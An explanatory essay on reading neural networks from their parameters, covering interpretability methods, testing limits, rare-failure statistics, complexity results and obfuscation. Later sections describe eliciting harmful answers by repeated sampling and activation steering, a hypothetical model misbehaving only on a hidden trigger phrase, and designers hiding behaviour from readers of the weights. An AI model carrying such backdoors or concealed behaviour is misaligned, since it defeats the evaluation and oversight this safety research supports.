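# Can large neural networks be understood from their parameters rather than from their input-output behaviour?

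## What is there to read inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples, and after that they stay fixed. Such networks now write software and prove theorems, yet the people who build them usually cannot say which calculation inside the network produced a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into the algorithm it carries out. Its most ambitious goal is to understand a network the way a programmer understands a program, by reading the code rather than trying every input.

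### Layers and weights

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, so that each result is a weighted sum of the inputs. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. A neuron is a unit that computes a weighted sum and applies the nonlinear function to it. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing a particular input.

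Ten parameters are enough to show the whole arrangement. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a study of very small networks by the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, includes a network that its researchers constructed by hand. It receives two numbers, first x₀ and then x₁, and has to report the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. Written out, it computes:

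    a  = ReLU(x₀)                b  = ReLU(−x₀)
    a′ = ReLU(−a + b + x₁)       b′ = ReLU(a − b − x₁)
    score₀ = a′ − b′             score₁ = −a′ + b′

Every coefficient here is a parameter with the value +1 or −1. Two of them multiply the incoming number (the same two at both steps), four carry the results of the first step into the second, and four produce the scores. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first pair of activations is 3 and 0, the second pair is 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2. Position 0, which holds the 3, gets the higher score, so the answer is right.

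### The transformer

Large language models use a more elaborate design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to reverse engineering. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix supplies a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. The stream does no processing itself, and the paper treats it as a communication channel because any layer can take in what any earlier layer has added.

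Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current token. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, processes each token's stream separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinearity and a second matrix multiplication. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

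Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with a transformer so small that four lines define it. It has one attention head and no MLP layer:

    h₀ = xE + P
    A  = softmax(h₀ Q Kᵀ h₀ᵀ / √d)
    h₁ = h₀ + A h₀ V O
    logits = h₁ U

Here x records which tokens are present, E holds a vector for each token, P adds a vector for each position, and h₀ and h₁ are the residual stream before and after the attention head. Q and K determine how much each position draws on each earlier one (the softmax excludes later positions), V and O determine what the head copies between positions, and U is the unembedding. The width of the stream, d, is 32 in this network. The vocabulary is the whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the task is to name the largest of four such numbers. The matrices have 8,320 parameters in total.

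A large model has many more of the same parts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers with MLPs throughout. According to Elhage and colleagues, a large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Behaviour, activations and parameters

An investigator can study a neural network's behaviour, its activations or its parameters. Behaviour, meaning which outputs the model gives for which inputs, is the most accessible. Black-box methods choose inputs and observe only outputs, so they work on any model, including one available only through a company's interface. But they give no insight into how the model reaches its outputs, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field. White-box methods can also examine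 activations or parameters.

Activations and parameters differ in one respect that matters for everything that follows. Activations change with each input and parameters do not. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a formula that makes the division exact. They work with transcoders, which are substitute layers that imitate an MLP layer using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. (A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction among its activations.) In their simplest formula the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is a product of two factors:

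    effect = (activation of the earlier feature on this token) × (fixed connection between the two features)

Only the first factor requires an input. The second comes from multiplying vectors of weights, so it is the same for every text the model processes.

Most interpretability research has concentrated on the first factor. Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, gather the passages that activate a feature most, and ask another language model what the passages have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes this as the predominant approach to features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into features. *Paper Summary* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise says that the field has mainly tried to understand activations because the parameters look like enormous, inscrutable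 matrices. Researchers have learned a good deal from this work about what networks represent. But a record of activations, like a behavioural test, covers only the inputs that somebody ran. If a feature responds to one phrase that appears nowhere in the collection, the gathered passages will not show it.

Fewer methods start from the parameters, and many of those still use data to establish what a weight means. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies language models trained to have mostly zero weights. The method ablates (removes) each nonzero weight and measures how the model's predictions change on text held back from training. A language model then proposes short Python functions to describe the contexts where the predictions changed most. The evidence about each parameter is therefore the model's behaviour on a sample of text. In *Interpreting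 Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. In a good split, by their criterion, only a few pieces matter on any one input, which they can check only by running the model on inputs.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues came closer to doing without a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, finds candidate tokens for a feature by looking for unusually strong connections in the weights, then runs each candidate through the model and discards those that fail to activate the feature. They added this check because some connections that look strong in the weights do not hold up in context, and they conclude that much of a transformer's behaviour cannot be interpreted from weights alone. That conclusion is fair for methods that examine one connection at a time, but it cannot be true of the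 parameters as a whole. Q, K and the other matrices also determine how the network responds to context, so the information is in the parameters but is difficult to extract.

Some work uses no data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular vector decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, to the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Earlier analyses of CLIP needed large image collections. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and must work out what that network does without running it.

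A toy case from Elhage and colleagues shows why weights are sometimes easy to read without data. A transformer with no layers has only an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix. Multiplying the two gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and each entry is the score the model gives the second token when the first has just appeared. One entry, for example, is the score for "Obama" after "Barack". The table is readable because its rows and columns are tokens, whose meaning is already known. Weights deep inside a larger network are harder to read because the quantities they connect are unlabelled.

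### Programs and networks

Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, explained that difficulty by comparing networks with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) he likens the parameters to a program binary, the compiled form of a program, which a machine can execute but which no longer has the names and comments that made it readable. He sets out these correspondences:

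| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Comparing a network's parameters to a program's code is attractive because people do understand programs that have too many possible inputs to try one by one. They can do this because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of those inputs. But Olah points out that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a parameter describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on what those two activations represent. This is why many weight-based methods still need data, which they use to work out what the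 activations represent.

Somebody who reverse-engineers a binary has to work out how memory divides into variables before asking what each variable holds. Olah reports that treating each neuron in a network as one variable often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The word "feature" has no settled definition. In the simple definition, a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a car in an image, that the network encodes as a direction among its activations. Olah finds this unsatisfactory because it leaves out any feature that humans do not understand. Bereska and Gavves instead define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person would recognise them.

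Software engineers write source code for neural networks too, but it is short. *nanoGPT*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training and fine-tuning medium-sized language models, defines the transformer architecture in about 300 lines and can load the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits the training procedure and the network into 200 lines of Python. The parameters take up far more space. Llama 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion of them, which at two bytes each make a 140-gigabyte file, according to a calculation by Karpathy that the programmer Simon Willison reported in 2023.

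A person could read the 300 lines in an afternoon and learn how many layers there are and in what order the multiplications happen, but almost nothing about whether the model can produce French. The same program produces gibberish when its matrices are filled with random numbers and English prose when they hold GPT-2's parameters. In Olah's table the short source file corresponds to the processor, so the program that would have to be read is the 140 gigabytes of parameters.

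### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding" a network can mean describing what its parts do, predicting its behaviour quantitatively, or proving a claim about all inputs. Success at one of these levels is easily mistaken for success at another.

For the ten-parameter network, all three are within reach of school algebra. A description could say that, after the second step, one neuron holds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀ and the other holds the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁, or zero if there is no excess. A quantitative prediction is that, for inputs drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the winning score will be greater than 1 about 48 per cent of the time. This can be worked out without running the network, because the winning score equals the distance between the two inputs. It can also be proved that the network gives the right answer for every pair of unequal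 numbers, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every number z, so score₀ is always x₁ − x₀ and score₁ is its negative.

In larger networks, a description of the parts can be convincing without being a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives an example from a vision model in which researchers found a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. One neuron detects curves, a later neuron also detects curves, and the weights between them have a pattern that makes sense for passing the information along. This description is convincing, but it guarantees nothing about the later neuron, because another neuron could be cancelling the signal. A proof would have to rule that out.

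For the second grade, the usual baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling predicts average behaviour well but requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so ARC asks for an estimate deduced from the network's structure, which it now calls a mechanistic estimate. It is made by assuming that parts of the network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and it can then be revised. It need not make sense to a human. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

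A proof gives the strictest guarantee of the three, but it need not involve any insight. Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form "the average score over this distribution of inputs is at least b". Such a statement covers every possible input but allows failures on some of them. One way to prove it is to run the network on every input and add up the results, which treats the network as a black box and explains nothing. Gross and colleagues therefore also measure how much computation a proof takes. They shorten proofs by using what they know about the mechanism, and for whatever they cannot explain, they have to assume the values that would lower the score most.

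## Why might reading the code work where testing every input cannot?

Running a network on every possible input is feasible only when there are few enough inputs. The small transformer that Gross and colleagues studied takes four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Most useful systems have far too many inputs for this. Computer scientists faced this problem long before large neural networks existed, and they addressed it by looking at how the system is built.

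### Dijkstra's multiplier

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the case in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) using a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of such integers, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The computer would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed the circuit to be right for every pair because nobody knew in advance which pairs would come up.

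Faster hardware has since made this test feasible. At a billion multiplications per second, it would take about seven months. But adding one bit to each factor quadruples the number of pairs. Processors now multiply 64-bit integers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing them all would take about 11 trillion years even on a machine a billion times faster.

Somebody who treats the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample of inputs, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of a convincing demonstration lay in "taking the structure of the mechanism into account". This can be quite easy for a multiplier. A full adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, has only eight possible inputs, and an engineer can check them all. It then follows by induction that a chain of adders is correct for numbers of any length, and a multiplier can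 be built from such chains, which add shifted copies of one factor. The reasoning takes a few pages, whereas testing every input would take 10,000 years. Dijkstra thought the same was true of programs, and famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

### Exponentially many inputs, finitely many parameters

Olah applied this reasoning to neural networks in his 2022 essay. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so he asked how anyone could understand a function over that space without taking exponential time. He answered that the parameters are a finite description of the network, like a program's code, and that people could understand the network through them if they can learn to read them. He also mentioned studying toy networks with few input dimensions, or studying how a network behaves close to one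 particular input, but neither approach explains a large network as a whole.

The difference in size is enormous even for a very small language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens. Since 4,096 is 2¹², the number of full-length inputs is

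    4,096^1,024 = 2^(12 × 1,024) = 2^12,288

which has 3,700 digits when written out. Inputs of only five tokens already outnumber Dijkstra's multiplications by 64 to 1. The model has about 2.9 million parameters. A person who looked at one parameter per second, without sleeping, would get through them in 34 days.

All of the model's outputs come from those 2.9 million parameters. They are too few to store a separate answer for each input, so the model has to reuse them across inputs. This reuse is the best reason to expect to learn something from reading them. A true statement about what a weight matrix does applies to every input that passes through it, including inputs nobody has run.

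Larger models have far more to read. Reading Llama 70B at one parameter per second would take about 2,200 years. Olah replies that compiled operating systems are also very large, yet engineers can often understand them eventually. But in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he guesses that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

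The operating-system comparison shows that size alone doesn't make a program impossible to understand by reading it. It is weaker as evidence about trained networks, because people wrote the operating system in pieces they could understand. Dijkstra told programmers that they had to produce "usefully structured" programs so that correctness could be demonstrated. He did not claim that every program can be understood from its text. Training a network involves no such requirement. As Olah himself points out in the talk, software goes from a goal to source code to a binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the parameters.

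### A network that a person can read

Reading does work on a network with one neuron:

    output = ReLU(a − b) + b

The network's coefficients are +1 for a and −1 for b on the way into the neuron, +1 on the way out, and +1 for the copy of b that bypasses the neuron. The network returns the larger of its two inputs. If a ≥ b, the neuron gives a − b and the output is a. Otherwise, the neuron gives 0 and the output is b. This proof covers every pair of real numbers, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many pairs.

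The result can also be used to prove what larger networks do. Three copies of the network find the largest of four numbers by comparing two pairs and then comparing the larger number from each. In the same way, 1,023 copies find the largest of 1,024 numbers. Each neuron in that larger network can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰²³ possible patterns, far too many for a proof to handle one by one. To prove that the network works, it is enough to know that each copy returns the larger of its two inputs and that the largest of the numbers picked from each group is the largest overall.

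The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Suppose a is 1 and b is −10²⁰. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a − b rounds to 10²⁰, so adding b makes the network return 0 instead of 1. Billions of tests with numbers between −10 and 10 would show only tiny rounding errors. A reader who knows how the machine rounds can find the failure by looking at the subtraction.

### What the argument assumes

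The maximum network is readable because four things are true of it:

- Its description is finite.
- The description divides into parts.
- Each part has a meaning that stays the same in every context.
- Facts about the parts combine cheaply into facts about the whole.

Every trained network has a finite description, but it may not meet the other three conditions. For example, a table of all 2⁵⁴ products would be a finite description of Dijkstra's multiplier, but checking the table would take as many steps as testing the circuit. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 meets more of the conditions, since its code is short and consists of simple, well-documented operations. However, its designers combined those operations so that, as far as anybody knows, the only practical way to find an input with a chosen output is to keep trying inputs. Complexity theorists have shown that questions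 about neural networks can be similarly hard to answer, even with all the weights.

Stable meaning is the condition that interpretability researchers worry about most. According to Turner, Wu and Batson, a neuron's contribution in a language model typically depends on the context. For example, a large model might contain the maximum network, with a and b representing temperatures in some texts and prices in others. The one-line proof would still hold, but a description of what the model is comparing would need a separate clause for each kind of text. If the number of kinds grew as fast as the number of inputs, the description would be exponentially long again.

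Olah considers this the central task. He thinks a programmer could manage without modularity, the division of a program into separate sections, though it makes code easier to follow. He thinks a program whose memory did not divide into variables with coherent meanings would be much harder to understand. He has some reason to hope that networks have such variables. A nonlinearity like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages a network to give a feature its own neuron, much as processor instructions that work on bytes encourage programmers to keep one thing in each byte. In the talk he describes a car detector in the image model InceptionV1. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read those weights. Neurons that mix unrelated features cannot be interpreted so simply.

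Small errors also accumulate when the parts are combined. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. Likewise, if an explanation of a network consists of 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. Dijkstra also warned against assuming that a method that works on a small example will work on one a thousand times larger. The one-layer language model has about 700,000 times as many parameters as the maximum network.

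### Realistic inputs

Most of the 2^12,288 possible inputs are gibberish that no user would ever type, but the realistic ones may still be too many to study directly because they also vary in a very large number of ways. Given any natural photograph, for example, one can make another by letting some object enter the frame from any side. Olah was once committed to studying only realistic inputs, but gave up the approach because of this variation.

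A rough count for text leads to the same conclusion. If only two of the 4,096 tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 2¹⁰²⁴ realistic inputs of full length, a number with 309 digits.

It is also hard to predict which inputs will be realistic. Dijkstra's users could not say which multiplications they would need, and a company that releases a language model cannot say what people will type into it next year. Some of them will look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

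### Averages and rare failures

Sampling is a more serious alternative to reading, because it does not require anyone to try all the inputs. Leung (2000), in *Monte Carlo Simulations*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that the error of a Monte Carlo estimate is purely statistical and has nothing to do with the number of dimensions. With N samples, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For an event that happens at a rate r, the standard error of the estimated rate is

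    √( r(1 − r) / N )

If a model answers wrongly on 10 per cent of inputs, 10,000 random tests will measure that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The standard error is the same whether the model has a thousand possible inputs or 2^12,288. So for questions about average behaviour, the exponential growth of the input space is not a reason to read the weights. Anyone who wants to answer such a question from the weights has to show that doing so takes less compute than sampling or is more accurate.

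A model that fails once in a million inputs will probably pass 10,000 tests without a failure, so the tester has to work out how high the failure rate could still be. If the failure rate is p, the chance of N clean tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the highest failure rate that N clean tests cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this formula for small medical trials in which no patient was harmed. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the result is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

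| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

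*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks. If a tester wants to know whether a model answers 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts harmfully, and sees no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the odds of the higher rate are divided by about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result divides the odds by only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur examined eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

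Real models have failures that small tests miss. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained to refuse them. When the model always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

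But testers can do better than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues made a model more likely to misbehave by adding a vector to its residual stream. They drew answers from this altered model, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but their version is not a black-box method because it changes the model's internal activations. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each test query was to elicit bad behaviour and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

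These methods weaken the case for reading the weights, but they depend on assumptions that a rare failure can break. Both the forecasts and the rule of three assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so a clean record provides no guarantee about unfamiliar kinds of input. Extrapolation also needs some sign of the problem in the tested queries. Suppose that the one-layer model misbehaved only when a particular ten-token phrase appeared in its input. A random full-length input would contain the phrase about once in 10³³ tries, so sampling would estimate the model's average behaviour very accurately without revealing the phrase. Whatever makes the model react to the phrase must be somewhere in its 2.9 million parameters, although finding it could conceivably take as much work as trying the phrases one by one.

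## Does having the code help in principle?

Anyone who has a program's code can also run it, so having the code is never worse than testing alone. Computer scientists have studied how much more can be learned from the code, mostly for Boolean circuits, which turn a fixed number of bits into an output using AND, OR and NOT gates. These results matter for neural networks because a large enough circuit can reproduce everything a computer does when it runs a network on inputs of a fixed length, including the rounding.

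### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Rice proved in his doctoral thesis that no algorithm can reliably work out what programs do. Chapman and Williams (2021) give the modern statement in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on their input-output behaviour. "Returns 0 on every input" is semantic, but "contains fewer than 100 instructions" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of programs, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every machine whether it has the property.

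The proof relies on programs that may never finish. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program M will halt. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program returns 0 on every input. We could then write a program that runs M, ignores the result and returns 0. This program returns 0 on every input exactly when M halts, so applying the algorithm to it would determine whether M halts, which is impossible.

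A network with a fixed input length always finishes, and it has finitely many inputs. Given enough time, a computer could run the one-layer language model on all 2^12,288 of its full-length inputs and settle any question about its behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply directly to such a network, and the obstacle is the time the analysis takes. The theorem can apply to a larger system in which a network runs in a loop with unlimited external memory.

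Non-trivial semantic properties are undecidable for programs in general, but they don't all take exponentially long to decide for circuits. For example, whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 is such a property, and anyone can settle it by running the circuit once.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

That example is easy because a single query answers it, without any need to read the code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, therefore proposed a "scaled-down" version of Rice's theorem, which later authors call the Black-Box Hypothesis. It compares a white-box analyst, who receives the circuit itself, with a black-box analyst, who can only query it but knows the number of input bits and an upper bound on the circuit's size. Both may use randomness, and both must finish in polynomial time, which means their running time grows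 no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The hypothesis is that a black-box analyst can decide any semantic property that a white-box analyst can decide under these limits.

If the hypothesis is true, reading the code never makes an infeasible question about behaviour feasible. It could still make a feasible question a million times faster to answer, because the hypothesis ignores polynomial savings. The hypothesis also doesn't cover questions about how a circuit works, such as what a particular gate contributes, because those questions are not semantic.

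The most important test case is circuit satisfiability, the question of whether any input makes a circuit output 1. A circuit with n input bits may output 1 on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs, so a black-box analyst needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries. The hypothetical language model that misbehaves only on one ten-token phrase raises the same problem. Nobody knows whether a white-box analyst can always do much better.

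Circuit satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For this problem, the proof is an input that makes the circuit output 1. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a white-box analyst could decide satisfiability efficiently but a black-box analyst still could not, so the hypothesis would be false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore prove that P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

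Refuting the hypothesis also looks hard. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) shows that many possible counterexamples would yield surprisingly fast algorithms for satisfiability. One such counterexample would be a white-box analyst who could tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, which a black-box analyst cannot do without seeing essentially every output. The white-box analyst could then test a circuit C for satisfiability by using a known randomised method to convert it into a new circuit. If C never outputs 1, neither does the new circuit, but if C sometimes outputs 1, the new circuit has a reasonable chance of doing so on exactly one input. After enough attempts, the analyst will find an odd count if and only if C is satisfiable.

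Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to any property that meets two conditions. The property must be easy to decide from the code, and there must be a function with a fairly small circuit for which changing the output on any one of exponentially many inputs changes whether the property holds. If such a property were a counterexample to the hypothesis, satisfiability would have circuits of subexponential size. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when satisfiability is easy, but their proof does not cover every possible counterexample.

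Chapman and Williams obtained definite answers by limiting the analyst's computing power. For example, they proved that an analyst limited to polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can decide only trivial semantic properties of general circuits. The proof takes a function f that is too hard for the analyst. For each string y, they write a circuit that computes f(y) and then, depending on the result, behaves like a circuit with the property or like one without it. An analyst that could recognise the property could therefore compute f(y). So how much an analyst can learn from code depends on its computing power relative to the code's. In 2021, Chapman and Williams described the original hypothesis, which has a stronger analyst, as still a major open problem.

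### Programs that always reveal more through their code

Barak and colleagues did prove that code sometimes helps. They were studying obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but is unintelligible. An ideal obfuscator would make the program a "virtual black box", so that whatever anyone could efficiently compute from the rewritten code, they could also compute from queries alone. The proof that this is impossible in general uses two functions, each depending on the same two secret strings, α and β, of k random bits:

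    secret(x) = β if x = α, otherwise 0
    tester(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, otherwise 0

The first function returns zeros everywhere except at one secret point. The tester takes a whole program P as input, runs it on that point and checks the answer.

Someone who can only query these functions learns almost nothing and cannot tell the secret function from one that always returns 0. If k is 128, a billion guesses at α have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including the right one. The tester doesn't help, because it returns 1 only for a program that already produces β at α.

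Somebody who has the code of both functions can tell the secret function from a program that always returns 0 at once, by running the tester on its code. The tester returns 1 for the secret function and would almost certainly return 0 for the other program. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because the obfuscated programs must still compute the same functions. The two functions can also be combined into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects between them. Somebody who has that program's code can set the bit each way to recover the two parts, then run the tester on the code of the secret function.

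Circuits need a further idea because each accepts inputs of only one size, and an obfuscated circuit might be too big for its tester to take as input. Barak and colleagues designed a tester that lets the reader run the other circuit gate by gate on an encrypted copy of α. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and which underlie most of cryptography. They obtained a family of circuits whose original code anyone can reconstruct from any circuit that computes the same function, although no efficient algorithm limited to queries can guess even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than chance.

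If factoring large numbers is hard, such families exist even among threshold circuits of constant depth. Each gate in these circuits compares a sum of its inputs with a threshold, much like a simple artificial neuron, so having the code can still help with shallow networks of this kind. The theorem also refutes a version of the Black-Box Hypothesis in which the analyst has to be right only about circuits from a specified collection. The original hypothesis remains open because there the analyst must handle every circuit, and checking whether an unfamiliar circuit matches a member of the family may be hard.

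Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It also relies on an odd way of reading code, since the analyst succeeds by running one piece of code on another and need not understand either. The theorem proves that code can contain usable information that queries do not reveal, but not that a person could understand that information.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof does not rule out. An obfuscator of this kind rewrites circuits so that, given two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell which of the two was rewritten. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe this is possible. Under cryptographic assumptions, a network's designer can hide some of its behaviour from any efficient reader of the weights. ARC studies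 a related problem, using a formal notion of backdoors, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

### Verifying a neural network

Questions about a network can be hard to answer even when nobody has tried to conceal anything in it. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a given kind of output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

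A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The NP-complete problem 3-SAT consists of a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One neuron can check each clause, and one more can combine the m results:

    c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z)
    output = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

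The value c₁ is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and the output is 1 only if every clause is true. So the network can output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Extra neurons can deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can correctly determine, for all such networks, whether the network can output 1.

Yet the network is readable. Its weights are small whole numbers, and every neuron has a simple, fixed meaning. It meets all but one of the conditions that made the maximum network easy to understand. The exception is that combining facts about its parts into facts about the whole takes a lot of computation. Researchers could therefore label every neuron in a network and still not know its worst-case behaviour.

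Very narrow networks are no easier in the worst case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the known hardness results to networks with a single input number and only three neurons per layer. The digits of that number can encode the true and false values in a 3-SAT puzzle. For these networks, deciding whether the output stays at or above 1 on every input of this form is coNP-complete. (A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, in this case a single counterexample.) Counting the inputs that give an output of exactly zero is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are quick to check. Whether P equals NP remains open, so neither result proves that a fast algorithm is impossible.

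### The cost of an explanation

Other researchers have measured how hard it is to compute explanations. Barceló and colleagues proposed this approach in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They define a type of model as more interpretable the more efficiently a computer can find explanations for it. They mostly studied local explanations, which concern the model's output on one input. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Bassan, Amir and Katz added global explanations, which must hold for all inputs.

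Their central notion is a sufficient set of input variables. A set is locally sufficient if fixing those variables at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever the others are. It is globally sufficient if this is true starting from every input. A variable is redundant if no minimal sufficient set needs it, and necessary if every sufficient set includes it. For multilayer ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs, the complexities are:

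| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of variables sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k variables? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this variable redundant? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this variable necessary? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What share of the ways to fill in the other variables keeps the prediction? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

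Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ- and Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than NP- and coNP-complete ones. Surprisingly, then, finding a smallest sufficient set is easier for all inputs than for a single input.

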